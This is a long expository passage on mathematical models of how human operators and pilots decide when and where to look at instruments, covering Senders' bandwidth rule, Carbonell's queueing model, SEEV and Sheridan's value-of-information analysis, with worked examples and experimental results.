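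The points on the straight line relating looking rate to bandwidth are averages over many looks and many people, so they don't show when people looked. Someone who looks at a dial every four seconds has the same average rate as someone who looks three times in quick succession and then ignores it for eleven seconds. The line also doesn't show that people had learned anything about bandwidth. In the Delft videos, the needles' average speeds ranged from 6 degrees a second on the slowest dial to 44 on the fastest, and their correlation with bandwidth is 0.99. Someone who looked at each dial in proportion to how fast its needle moved would therefore produce a line almost as straight as that of Senders' ideal observer.

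To do so, a person would have to see movement on dials they were not looking at. Senders had tried to prevent this by placing his dials 12 degrees apart and using thin needles. Yet in an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1955, people could distinguish needle positions 45 degrees apart almost perfectly on a dial 40 degrees from their line of sight.

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested the role of peripheral vision by showing 33 students the Delft videos, shortened to a minute. In half the trials, the students could see the whole screen. In the other half, they saw only a circular window that followed their gaze and was slightly larger than one dial, so they could not see the other five dials.

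| | Whole screen | Window only |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of looks per second against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Crossings detected (percent) | 46.8 | 31.1 |
| Presses of the space bar per second | 0.59 | 0.37 |

With the window, the students looked at fast dials only slightly more often than slow ones. The steepest slope for any student was 0.34, below the average slope with the whole screen visible. The students no longer looked more at dials whose needles were moving fast, but they still spent more time on dials whose needles were near the threshold. This would be expected if movement at the edge of vision draws the eyes to a dial and the needle's position then determines how long they stay.

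The detection scores overstate how much the students saw. The needles crossed a threshold about once a second, and each crossing had a one-second period in which a press would count. By a rough calculation, someone pressing at random 0.59 times a second could match up to a third of the crossings. The 2018 students' 31 percent score on the slowest dial may therefore include few real detections. In the 2023 experiment, about four presses in five matched a crossing both with and without the viewing window. The window seems to have made the students see fewer crossings, but did not make their presses less accurate.

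The abstract of *Supplementary data for the article Expectancy or Salience* (2023), posted a month before the article, calls salience (how strongly something catches the eye) the "prime driver" of attention in this task. The article draws a milder conclusion, that salience and bandwidth both matter, and the data support it. Even with the window, the students spent more of their time looking at the fast dials at the end of each minute than at the beginning, so they were learning something about the dials that they could not have picked up from the edge of their vision.

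The experiment was also unlikely to show much effect of learning, because the dials changed places every minute and what a student had learned about a position was soon out of date. Eisma and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with one fixed arrangement and many hours of practice over days or weeks.

Results from Senders' students, who had practised for ten hours or more, suggest that longer practice may not make people sensitive to all the information in the signals. In one run, Senders and colleagues made the 0.12 Hz needle follow the 0.20 Hz needle closely, with a correlation of 0.9. Only one of the five students noticed, and as a group they spent only about 7 percent less time on the two dials than they would have spent on independent ones.

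The other result comes from the student with the dead dial, whose needle could not attract her by moving. In the first minute she looked at it 20 times, about two-thirds as often as the other students looked at the same dial when it was working, so she must have expected it to move. This expectation faded quickly, and her looks fell to 6 in the fifth minute, 2 in the sixth and none in the tenth. Under the 2W rule she was right to stop, because a needle that never moves has a bandwidth of zero. In a cockpit or a control room, however, a needle that stops moving may mean that the instrument has failed.

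## Choosing which instrument to look at next

An operator who only has to notice when a needle reaches its threshold has no reason to look at fixed intervals, because the last reading affects how soon they need to look again. In the 1960s a group at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the Massachusetts engineering firm where Senders and Carbonell worked, modeled this mathematically, first for a single dial and then for a whole panel.

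### When to look at the same dial again

Senders and colleagues included a rule by their colleague Jerome Elkind in the 1966 report. Under this rule, the operator waits as long as possible between looks while keeping the chance that the needle is beyond the threshold L at or below a small, fixed value.

The derivation uses the earlier formulas for a reading that has gone stale. After a last reading of Y, they give a best guess of ρ(τ)Y with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²). The operator adds a safety margin of n standard deviations to the best guess. With n = 2.33, the needle has a 1 percent chance of being above the top of the margin. The top of the margin starts at the last reading, and the next look is due when it reaches the threshold:

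ρ(τ) × Y + n × σ × √(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L

Dividing by σ and squaring turns this into a quadratic equation in ρ. If a = Y/σ and b = L/σ, the solution is

ρ = [ab + n√(n² + a² − b²)] / (n² + a²)

As the autocorrelation decays, it reaches the larger of the quadratic's two roots first. The operator then finds the time at which the autocorrelation has fallen to this larger root, ρ. For an exponential curve with time constant α, that time is −α ln ρ.

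Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the operator tolerates a 1 percent risk, and the time constant is 10 seconds.

| Last reading | ρ when the next look is due | Seconds until the next look |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ below average | 0.25 | 13.7 |
| At the average | 0.51 | 6.7 |
| 0.5σ above | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 1σ above | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 1.5σ above | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| 2σ above (at the threshold) | 1.00 | 0 |

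An interval of 0.3 seconds is shorter than a typical look, so an operator who finds the needle at 1.5σ should keep watching it. The Delft students similarly looked longer at dials near the threshold.

The rule limits only the risk that the needle is over the threshold at the moment of the next look. The needle may cross the threshold and come back before then. In the example, the chance that it crosses at some time during the 6.7 seconds is a little over 3 percent, not 1 percent. The difference matters more for an operator who accepts more risk. A needle with a threshold at 2σ spends about 2.3 percent of its time above it, so an operator who accepts a 2.3 percent risk (n = 2) and finds the needle at its average never has to look again. Elkind considered a result of this kind sensible, but the operator would miss the roughly 82 seconds of every hour that the needle spends over the threshold.

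Elkind also allowed for only one threshold, but many instruments have an upper and a lower one. Senders and colleagues wrote that the costs of looking and of missing a crossing should determine the tolerable risk, but the rule's derivation takes that risk as given and does not include costs.

Another colleague, M. Grignetti, avoided having to choose a risk. In one version of his model, the operator looks when the needle is most likely to be over the threshold, at ρ = Y/L. In another, the operator looks as soon as the risk has risen to what it would be if nobody had ever looked, at ρ = 2LY/(L² + Y²). After a reading of 1σ in the same example, the first version gives an interval of 6.9 seconds, with a 4.2 percent risk at the moment of looking. The second gives 2.2 seconds and 2.3 percent, and Elkind's rule gives 1.3 seconds and 1 percent. The interval therefore depends on the operator's aim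 as well as on the needle's movement.

Unlike the 2W rule, these rules can be tested by checking whether operators look again sooner when a reading is closer to the threshold. In their 1969 report, Senders and colleagues predicted a strong correlation of this kind in pilots' eye movements but left the analysis for later.

### When several looks are due at once

An operator with one dial can always look when the rule requires it. With several dials, one may need checking while the operator is still looking at another, so the dials form the queue that Senders and colleagues described. Queueing theory, the mathematics of customers waiting for service, can show how long the dials wait.

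To calculate how often a dial has to wait, an analyst needs the distribution of times between successive looks falling due, d(t), and the distribution of look lengths, o(t). If even the longest look is shorter than the shortest time between demands, no dial ever waits. For other cases, Senders and colleagues gave the probability of simultaneous demand as the integral of d(t) × o(t). This integral measures how far the two distributions overlap, but it has units of 1/seconds, so it cannot be a probability. The chance that a second look falls due during the current one is the integral of d(t) multiplied by the chance that a look lasts longer than t.

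To estimate the delays roughly, suppose that each look takes 0.4 seconds, that looks fall due at random on a very large panel, and that the operator makes them in the order they fall due.

| Looks due per second | Share of time spent looking (percent) | Chance that another falls due during a look (percent) | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 33 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 80 | 55 | 0.8 |
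| 2.4 | 96 | 62 | 4.8 |

The last row has the same load as Senders' six dials. With six dials, the wait could not exceed 2 seconds, because at most five looks could be ahead in the queue. Even during a short wait, though, the risk rises above what the operator was willing to accept.

Senders and colleagues planned to put the intervals from the conditional rules into this queue, but the 1966 report does not contain the combined model. It also leaves open which waiting dial the operator should check first. A pilot with both the altimeter and the clock waiting is unlikely to check them in the order they joined the queue.

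### Carbonell's model

In Carbonell's model (*A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, 1966), a pilot looks next at the instrument that would be most dangerous to leave unwatched. The danger depends on how likely the reading is to have passed its threshold and how much harm that would do. An aircraft's roll may change quickly without doing much harm, while a fuel gauge moves slowly but an unexpected reading could be disastrous. The harm also depends on the phase of flight, since an altitude error is more dangerous near the ground.

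For every instrument, the model pilot first estimates where the needle is now. Carbonell argued that a high-performance jet does not return to its intended height or speed by itself, whereas Senders and Elkind had assumed that needles drift back to their average. Without a correction, the best estimate therefore stays at the last reading, Y. If the pilot makes a correction, the best estimate t seconds later is Y × e^(−Kt), where K is how quickly the correction takes effect.

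The pilot then allows for uncertainty:

variance = σ² × (1 − ρ(t)² + Ht)

The first part is the same as in Elkind's rule. The term Ht, which Carbonell called divergence, makes the uncertainty grow without limit. It represents both the pilot forgetting the reading and the possibility of a steady drift.

A normal distribution with the best guess as its mean and the given variance gives the probability P that the reading is beyond either of its thresholds. The earlier airspeed example shows the effect of Carbonell's assumptions. The standard deviation is 5 knots, the time constant is 10 seconds and the pilot last saw the aircraft 5 knots fast. The table gives the chance that the airspeed is more than 10 knots above or below target.

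| Assumption | After 5 seconds (percent) | After 20 seconds (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed returns to target by itself | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| No return, no correction | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| No return, no correction, divergence H = 0.05 per second | 14.4 | 25.5 |
| Pilot corrects (K = 0.2 per second), no divergence | 2.1 | 4.4 |

Finally, the pilot combines each probability with the cost of passing that instrument's threshold:

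priority = cost × P / (1 − P)

The pilot looks next at the instrument with the highest priority. Suppose the costs, in arbitrary units, are 100 for altitude, 20 for airspeed and 5 for heading, and the probabilities are 0.5, 4 and 20 percent. The priorities are 0.50, 0.83 and 1.25, so the pilot looks at the heading. That look takes 0.4 seconds and resets the uncertainty about the heading to zero, while the risks on the other instruments keep rising. The pilot then repeats the calculation. A longer look means choosing the same instrument several times in a row, and if every priority is very low, the pilot has time to spare.

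For small probabilities, this comes close to choosing the look that removes the greatest expected loss, which would be cost × P. For large ones it does not. An instrument with a cost of 1 and a probability of 99 percent has a priority of 99, far ahead of an altimeter with a cost of 100 and a probability of 3 percent, whose priority is 3.1. By expected loss, the altimeter should come first, with 3 against 0.99. Carbonell divided by 1 − P to ensure that the pilot eventually looks at everything, however little it matters. An overloaded pilot who wanted to minimise losses might rightly never look at some instruments, so this part of the formula is better as a description of pilots than as advice to them. The rule is also short-sighted, because it picks the best look for this moment without considering which looks it will delay. (Scheduling theorists call a rule that ranks sources by a single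 number an index rule, and have studied when such rules are optimal.)

Mathematicians had analysed queues in which a customer's priority rises with waiting time, but the priorities in Carbonell's model also depended on the last reading and on cost. He could not solve the model with the queueing theory of the time, so he simulated it on a computer. When the divergence was high, the simulated pilot looked at the instruments almost periodically. When the last readings counted for more, it looked at them irregularly, as observers had found real pilots did under stress.

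### Three pilots in a flight trainer

*A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation* (Carbonell, Ward and Senders, 1968) compared the simulation with real eye movements. Senders and colleagues gave the details in the 1969 report. Three military pilots flew a Link trainer, a ground-based flight simulator, while electrodes near their eyes recorded where they looked and a computer stored the instrument readings ten times a second. The researchers then ran the model on those readings for 240 simulated looks, or 96 seconds of flight, and compared the model's share of looks at each instrument with the pilots'. The seven comparisons covered level flight and the start of a descent, a full turn, and a landing approach.

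The average gap between the predicted and actual shares ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points. These are the results for two of the pilots, J.F. and D.M., during the turn:

| Instrument | J.F., actual (percent) | J.F., model (percent) | D.M., actual (percent) | D.M., model (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 22.7 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Airspeed | 12.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Altimeter | 14.4 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
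| Pitch and roll | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
| Rate of climb | 14.4 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The model is off by about 2 percentage points per instrument for each pilot, whereas predicting one pilot's shares from the other's would be off by 7.5. So it captured differences between the two men. But much of that success came from the inputs the researchers gave it. Each run needed five constants per instrument. Two came from the recorded signals, and the threshold, cost and divergence came from a questionnaire that the pilots filled in after flying. Six instruments therefore required thirty constants, to predict five shares that must add up to 100 percent.

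The researchers also adjusted the constants after seeing trial runs. They changed how they calculated each signal's bandwidth, tried thresholds between the ones the pilots had given, and varied the size of the divergence. Pilots stated their costs both as numbers and on a graph, and in a couple of cases the researchers switched to the graph values because they fitted better. One pilot, D.M., first marked the rate of climb as not applicable in one phase of the flight and later gave it a cost. He almost never looked at it, and the researchers found that a cost of zero worked best. Another pilot had rubbed out his costs for the landing approach and written new ones. The new costs gave distorted results, so the researchers used the old ones, which they could still read.

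They suggested that thinking too hard about a practised skill makes people describe it less accurately. This may be true, but a procedure that lets the researcher choose between a pilot's answers cannot show whether pilots weigh the costs they report. A stricter test would set the model's constants using one flight, then use them to predict the next. It would also check the order of looks, because the model's main claim is about which instrument comes next, and many different sequences give each instrument the same share. Senders and colleagues themselves thought it was too early to use the model in design.

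Their evidence against the simple bandwidth model is stronger. For J.F. on the landing approach, the shares it predicted correlated negatively with the actual shares. A pilot who watches an instrument closely and corrects every deviation keeps the needle nearly still, so the bandwidth model predicts few looks at the instrument that gets the most. The power of the signals from the two landing-guidance needles was 0.018 for J.F. and 0.120 for another pilot, who seems to have controlled the aircraft less tightly. Carbonell's model can account for this because its pilot looks at instruments to prevent possible deviations as well as to observe actual ones.

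When an autopilot holds the needles still, the person watching might look as often as if they were flying, or only as often as the displayed movement requires. Senders and colleagues predicted something closer to the second, in which case automation would reduce the work of looking as well as the work of steering. They did not test this prediction, and it does not settle whether looking less is safe.

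Senders and Posner (1976) returned to the queueing approach in *A Queueing Model of Monitoring and Supervisory Behaviour*. They cite earlier work by Posner on closed queueing networks, in which a fixed number of customers leave and later come back. This suits a panel better than the textbook queue with an endless supply of new customers, because an instrument leaves the queue once the operator has checked it and later needs checking again.

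### The SEEV model

The best-known later model of where operators look is SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed around 2000. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form,

attraction of an area = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

The four weights s, ef, ex and v are constants. Salience is how strongly the area catches the eye, and effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the viewer expects something new there, and analysts usually estimate it from the area's bandwidth. Value is the importance of the task the area serves. An area's share of looks depends on its attraction relative to that of the other areas.

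In SEEV, expectancy comes from Senders, and value plays the same role as Carbonell's costs. In some versions Wickens and colleagues multiply the two, as Carbonell multiplied cost by probability, so constant change does not draw looks to an area that has no importance. SEEV in this form has no term for the last reading or the time since the last look. It can predict how people divide their looking over several minutes, but not when a needle near its threshold will draw the next look.

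Wickens and colleagues fitted the model to pilots and drivers in simulators, and it explained roughly 90% or more of the variance in how they divided their gaze. But these studies compare average shares across a few large areas, such as the view outside and a display inside, and some of those areas differ so much in importance that even a crude model would rank them correctly. Analysts also often use ranks for the model's four terms instead of measured quantities.

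Salience makes SEEV a descriptive model, because a flashing light attracts the eye even when it means nothing, and an ideal operator would ignore such a light. Effort is harder to classify. An ideal operator would take into account the time needed to move the eyes a long way. But the weight on effort is fitted to what people do, so it also includes any reluctance to turn the head when the look would be worth the time. Wickens and colleagues therefore treated expectancy and value as the factors that should guide a skilled operator.

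Even that part is an incomplete standard, because it ranks areas by the importance of their tasks and not by what a look would achieve. Looking at an instrument that is vital to a flight is worth nothing if the pilot would do the same thing whatever it showed.

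## Sheridan's model of the value of a look

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based his model on how a look helps the operator choose an action. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much better the outcome is, on average, when a person looks before choosing the best action. A look that could not change the action has no value, however surprising the reading. Shannon's measure of information, which Senders used, depends only on how unexpected the reading is.

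### What an instrument is worth

Sheridan (2006), in *Strategy for Optimum Acquisition of Information*, worked through an invented example for aviation planners deciding whether to install an instrument. A system is in one of four states, and the person or computer in charge can take one of six actions. The right action for a state scores zero, and every other action has a penalty.

| What the operator does | System normal (probability 0.93) | Worst failure (0.01) | Moderate failure (0.02) | Minor failure (0.04) | Average, weighted by probability |
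|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | −200 | −100 | −50 | −6 |
| Response to the worst failure | −40 | 0 | −20 | −40 | −39.2 |
| Response to a moderate failure | −20 | −50 | 0 | −30 | −20.3 |
| Response to a minor failure | −10 | −40 | −20 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Action A | −10 | −30 | −20 | −10 | −10.4 |
| Action B | −5 | −20 | −10 | −5 | −5.25 |

Someone who cannot see the state has to choose one action for all four. The last column gives the average result of each choice. For normal operation and for action B, the sums are

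0.93 × 0 + 0.01 × (−200) + 0.02 × (−100) + 0.04 × (−50) = −6

0.93 × (−5) + 0.01 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−10) + 0.04 × (−5) = −5.25

Action B is therefore the best blind choice. With a perfect instrument, the operator would take the right action in every state and lose nothing. The instrument is worth 0 − (−5.25) = 5.25, and the planners should buy it only if it costs less than that. In general, for states S with probabilities P(S) and actions A with worth W(S, A),

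value of information = Σ P(S) × max over A of W(S, A) − max over A of [Σ P(S) × W(S, A)]

In the first term the operator chooses after seeing the state, and in the second before.

Most of the 5.25 comes from the instrument showing when a precaution is unnecessary. Action B loses 4.65 on average because the operator takes a precaution when nothing is wrong, and only 0.60 because it is the wrong response to a failure.

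The value of the instrument also depends on the operator's alternatives. Sheridan included actions A and B as likely mistakes that suit none of the failures, yet B is the best choice without looking because it is never very bad. If B were unavailable, the operator would choose normal operation, which averages −6, and the instrument would be worth 6. If instead all three failures were ten times rarer, normal operation would lose only 0.6 on average and become the best choice without looking. The instrument would then be worth 0.6, even though running normally through the worst failure would still lose 200.

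Most instruments reveal less than the full state. Suppose the planners could buy only a warning light that shows that something has failed but not what. When the light is off, the operator runs the system normally and loses nothing. When it is on, which happens 7 percent of the time, action B is again the best choice, and its losses average 0.6 over all occasions. The light is therefore worth 5.25 − 0.6 = 4.65, or 89 percent of the value of the perfect instrument. The planners calculate this before seeing any signal, by working out the best response to each possible signal and averaging the results. Statisticians call this *preposterior analysis*.

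### How a reading loses its value

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, used the same method to calculate how long a supervisor should wait between looks, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls at each look using the best information available. After a look, the supervisor grows less certain of the state, as with a needle's position, until they know only its long-run probabilities.

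In the four-state example, suppose the worths in the table are amounts per hour. Suppose the system's state is redrawn from the same long-run probabilities at random moments, on average once every 10 hours. The chance that no redraw has happened after t hours is e^(−t/10).

| Age of the reading (hours) | Chance of no change (percent) | Value of the reading per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.25 |
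| 1 | 90 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 74 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 61 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 37 | 1.27 |
| 15 | 22 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.03 |
| 20.4 or more | 13 or less | 0 |

An operator who found the system normal should keep running it normally for 20.4 hours and then switch to action B. From then on, action B is the best choice whatever the last reading showed, so the reading no longer has any value. At the switch, the chance that the system is normal is 93.9 percent for this operator and 93 percent for someone who never looked, but the difference is too small to affect the choice.

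Written generally, the average worth of acting on a reading of age t is

V(t) = Σ P(S₀) × max over A of [Σ P(S at time t, given S₀) × W(S, A)]

where S₀ is the state at the last look. An operator who looks every T hours, at a cost of c per look, gets the average of V over the interval, less the price of looking:

net worth per hour = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ V(t) dt − c/T

When T is very short, the cost of frequent looks puts the net worth far below that of acting blind. As T grows, this cost falls quickly at first, and the net worth rises to a maximum. Beyond the maximum, a longer T reduces the cost only slightly, and the operator acts on older readings, so the net worth falls back towards that of the best blind action. If each look costs too much, the net worth has no maximum and rises towards the blind value without reaching it, so the best policy is never to look.

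### A worked interval

The calculation is easiest when the operator has to match a control to a wandering quantity and the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. An example is an operator who adjusts a boiler to follow the demand for steam. As shown earlier, the variance around the best guess t minutes after a reading is σ² × (1 − ρ(t)²). An operator who keeps the control at the best guess loses a × (1 − ρ(t)²) per minute on average, where a is the average loss per minute of someone who never looks. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially with time constant θ, averaging this loss over the interval and adding the price of looking gives

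cost per minute = a × [1 − (θ/2T) × (1 − e^(−2T/θ))] + c/T

Suppose that a is 1, θ is 10 minutes and a look costs 1, as much as a minute of never looking.

| Minutes between looks | Loss from old readings, per minute | Price of looks, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4.1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
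| 10 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Never looks | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best interval is about 4.1 minutes. An operator who looks every minute does worse than one who never looks.

Setting the slope of the cost curve to zero shows that the operator should look again when the current loss per minute has risen to the policy's average cost per minute. Both are 0.56 at 4.1 minutes. Waiting longer lowers the average before that point, because the current loss is still below it, and raises the average afterwards.

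A single reading, used until it is worthless, saves aθ/2 in total, which is 5 in this example. The operator should therefore never look if a look costs 5 or more.

| Cost of a look | Best interval (minutes) | Cost per minute at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 0.95 |
| 4.9 | 29 | 0.997 |
| 5 or more | never looks | 1.00 |

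When the cost of a look, c, is small, the best interval is close to √(cθ/a), so quadrupling the cost should roughly double the interval. Senders' rule does not include this cost. With the half-power bandwidth used earlier, it gives one look every 31 minutes. In Sheridan's model, that interval is best only if a look costs about 4.93, just below the cost at which looking stops being worthwhile.

Here, the last reading doesn't affect when the operator should look next, because the variance around the best guess grows at the same rate whether the needle was at its average or far from it. Elkind's operator, who had to catch a needle crossing a threshold, needed to look sooner after a high reading. Whether an operator should look at regular intervals therefore depends partly on how errors are penalized.

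The cost curve is also flat near its minimum. Any interval from 2.9 to 6.2 minutes keeps the cost within 5 percent of the minimum. Looking twice as often as the optimum raises the cost by 19 percent, and looking half as often raises it by 12 percent. An experimenter may therefore find that someone's interval is clearly wrong even though the error hardly affects the result.

### Sheridan and Rouse's experiment

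Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested whether people choose good intervals between looks. Working at their own pace, subjects had to predict a randomly wandering signal, deciding both when to look at it and where to set a control to match it. Their score combined the average penalty for looking with the mean squared difference between the signal and the control, as in the worked example. The signal was smoother than the one in the example because the experimenters passed random noise through a second-order filter, which makes a signal tend to keep moving in the same direction for a while. Subjects could therefore predict the signal better by using its speed as well as its position.

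The subjects departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. In particular, they were reluctant to choose long intervals even when they were optimal, and so looked too often.

One possible reason is that they predicted poorly, as Moray's account of these experiments suggests. Someone who predicts poorly has reason to look sooner. In the boiler example, an operator who leaves the control at the last reading, instead of moving it gradually back towards the average, loses 2a × (1 − ρ(t)) per minute and should look about every 3.5 minutes instead of every 4.1. The difference is small, so poor prediction of this sort would explain only slightly early looks.

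Sheridan and Rouse also asked which values of the task's parameters would have made each subject's behaviour most nearly optimal. They used the gap between these values and the true ones to measure how the subject's predictions differed from the best possible. Suppose someone in the boiler example looks every 2.7 minutes. This would be the best interval if a look cost 0.5 instead of 1, or if errors cost twice as much as they do. We cannot tell these two explanations apart from the intervals alone, because the best interval depends only on the ratio of c to a. A mistaken belief about how fast the demand varies could not by itself explain the 2.7-minute interval, because with the true costs no value of θ gives a best interval shorter than about 3.35 minutes.

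The control settings provide the missing evidence about θ. If θ is 10 minutes, the best setting three minutes after a reading is 74 percent of the way from the average to that reading. An operator who has already moved the control back to 50 percent is acting as if θ were 4.3 minutes.

Inferred values of this kind usefully describe how a person differs from the ideal, although a researcher with enough adjustable parameters could make almost any behaviour look optimal. They also do not show how much the person lost as a result. In the boiler example, looking every 2.7 minutes instead of every 4.1 raises the total cost by only 7 percent.

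### When the observer also steers

Sheridan's supervisor sees the state perfectly at each look and sees nothing between looks. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, had already modeled a pilot who sees all the instruments all the time, but sees the one straight ahead most accurately. They included peripheral vision because their colleagues Levison and Elkind had shown that pilots can, under some conditions, control two movements at once even when one of the displays is always at the edge of their vision.

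Every reading reaches the model pilot after a short delay and with some random error, or noise. The pilot combines the readings using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy measurements and knowledge of how the system behaves. The pilot then projects the estimate forward to make up for the delay and moves the controls in proportion to the estimated deviations. The proportions, called gains, minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort.

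Under these assumptions, the gains help determine the best place to look, but they do not depend on where the pilot looks. The pilot chooses the scan that minimises the estimation errors, each weighted by how strongly the controls respond to it, plus any direct penalty for looking. An error that would not affect the controls has no weight, so a look is again worth only as much as it improves what the pilot does. The control task determines the weights when the person steers, but the analyst has to choose them when the person only monitors.

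Baron and Kleinman worked out a simple case in which a pilot controls two independent, identical systems, each with its own display. Shifting the eyes takes 0.1 seconds, and a display in peripheral vision is 20 times as noisy (in variance) as one the pilot looks at directly. The best scan takes about 1.1 seconds, with a look of about 0.45 seconds at each display. They then varied the conditions one at a time:

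- If one system is less stable, its display gets more of the pilot's time. Once the other is stable enough, the pilot never looks straight at it and controls it entirely from the edge of vision.
- Larger disturbances, such as stronger gusts, shorten the scan.
- Noisier peripheral vision, which corresponds to moving the displays apart, also shortens the scan, but only up to a point. Beyond that, peripheral vision provides almost nothing, and further separation makes little difference.
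- A display that is hard to read even when the pilot looks straight at it lengthens the scan. If the direct view is no better than the peripheral one, the pilot has no reason to move the eyes at all.
- If controlling one system matters less, its display gets less time. The pilot stops looking at it before its importance reaches zero, because the look is no longer worth the time the eyes take to get there and back.

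These results are sensible, but Baron and Kleinman had not yet compared the looking part of the model with data. Earlier experiments had supported only the parts for control and prediction. Levison and Elkind's pilots took 2.5 to 3 seconds per scan in a similar two-system task, but their signals moved more slowly, so comparing their times with 1.1 seconds is not a fair test. Baron and Kleinman had also chosen the noise values arbitrarily. They hoped to measure them, but expected this to be very difficult and thought they might have to pick whatever values fitted the data. The predicted scan depends heavily on the noise, so a good fit obtained this way would be weak evidence that pilots look optimally.

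### What the operator must already know

Both models assume that the operator knows how the process behaves. An earlier model by Smallwood, which Baron and Kleinman describe, made this assumption explicit. Smallwood's observer builds an internal model from past readings and uses it to choose the dial most likely to be over its threshold. To apply this to Senders' four dials, Smallwood assumed that the internal model approximated the real signals well, which is plausible for people who had watched the dials for thirty days.

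In the boiler example, an error about θ does little harm. If the true time constant were 20 minutes instead of 10, the best interval would be 5.3 minutes, and the cost of still looking every 4.1 minutes would be about 3 percent above the minimum. The operator does need to know what kind of process it is, because a machine that fails silently stays broken instead of drifting back to its average.

Errors in estimating losses matter more. If a mismatch cost ten times as much as the operator believed, the best interval would be 1.1 minutes, and looking every 4.1 minutes would cost 77 percent more than necessary. Sheridan called the values in the 2006 table arbitrary, but he saw one benefit of the exercise in making planners estimate such numbers. Planners must also list the possible states. A failure that nobody has thought of has no column in the table, so the calculation gives no value to discovering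 it.

Finally, Sheridan's formula deals with one source at a time and assumes a fixed penalty for each look, but a pilot's penalty changes from moment to moment with what the other instruments are doing. The formula also leaves out the value of looks that teach the operator how the process behaves, although someone new to a plant may need many of them before the other numbers in the formula are worth using.

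## Moray's extensions: forgetting, linked instruments and practised operators

The supervisor in Sheridan's model remembers every reading perfectly and watches a single source. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Moray studied what happens when operators forget, when they watch many sources, and when they know from experience how the sources are connected.

### Forgetting a dial that has not moved

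Moray treated forgetting as a second source of uncertainty, on top of the needle's movement, so even a motionless dial needs another look from time to time. The simplest way to write this has the same form as Carbonell's formula with its divergence term:

variance of the operator's guess = σ² × (1 − ρ(t)² + ht)

Here h is the rate at which the memory of the reading decays. Suppose h is 0.02 per second, autocorrelation decays exponentially, and the operator looks again when the standard deviation of the guess reaches half of σ.

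| Time constant of the needle (seconds) | Seconds until the next look, perfect memory | Seconds until the next look, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 72 | 10.5 |
| Never moves | Never | 12.5 |

Forgetting makes almost no difference to how often the operator must check the fastest needle, because its reading is out of date before the operator can forget it. For slow needles, forgetting largely sets the interval between looks. The operator must check every dial at least once every 12.5 seconds, so a needle that moves ten times more slowly than another may need nearly as many looks. Senders' students looked at their slowest dials in a similar pattern.

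Moray cites two measurements of how fast such memories fade. Loftus found that air traffic controllers forgot 15 percent of the status information they were holding within 15 seconds. In unpublished work from 1979, Moray and Richards found that people's recall of simplified radar pictures dropped quickly after about 12 seconds. On these figures, an operator who needs to know the state of a motionless display would have to look at it several times a minute.

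A constant h is too simple, because forgetting depends on what people do between looks. In several experiments that Moray describes, people watched a series of lights go on and off and had to indicate the light that was on, the one before it, or the one before that. The last task was almost impossible. He concluded that people can keep track of about three items at most when new ones keep arriving. Each dial on a panel is a source of new items, so adding one makes the operator forget the other readings sooner, besides taking up time for its own looks. If the added dial raised h from 0.02 to 0.04, the motionless dial in the table would need a look every 6 seconds instead of every 12.5. Senders' sum leaves this effect out, because each dial's load in it is independent of the rest.

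Operators also have to remember roughly when they last looked at each source. If an alarm interrupts the scan, they must resume it at the right place, or some instrument may go unchecked for a very long time. In a 1973 experiment by Moray, Synnock and Richards with a static display, operators controlled how fast the information arrived and ended up looking at fixed intervals, perhaps because regular intervals are easier to keep track of. Moray suggests that they may have adjusted the rate until fixed intervals suited it. If so, people who can set the pace of a task may fit it to a comfortable rhythm of looking, whereas the bandwidth model assumes that they fit their looking to the task.

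### Fighter controllers

These ideas were mainly applied to fighter controllers, who watch a radar screen on the ground and direct a fighter pilot towards another aircraft. Moray and Richards recorded where radar operators looked, second by second, during this kind of work. The first column below comes from Moray's published probabilities, and the other two are calculated from them.

| What the operator was looking at | Chance of still looking at it a second later (percent) | Average length of a look (seconds) | Share of time (percent) |
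|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 49 | 2.0 | 49 |
| The fighter | 40 | 1.7 | 35 |
| The console | 56 | 2.3 | 5 |
| A "stranger" (another aircraft) | 31 | 1.4 | 2 |
| The tote board (written information) | 69 | 3.2 | 2 |

The operators spent more than four-fifths of their time on the two aircraft they were bringing together. They seldom looked at the tote board, but each look was long, probably because the board held a lot of information and was hard to read. During those looks they could not see the radar. Moray concluded that designers should first shorten the time it takes to read a display, because that frees time for the other displays.

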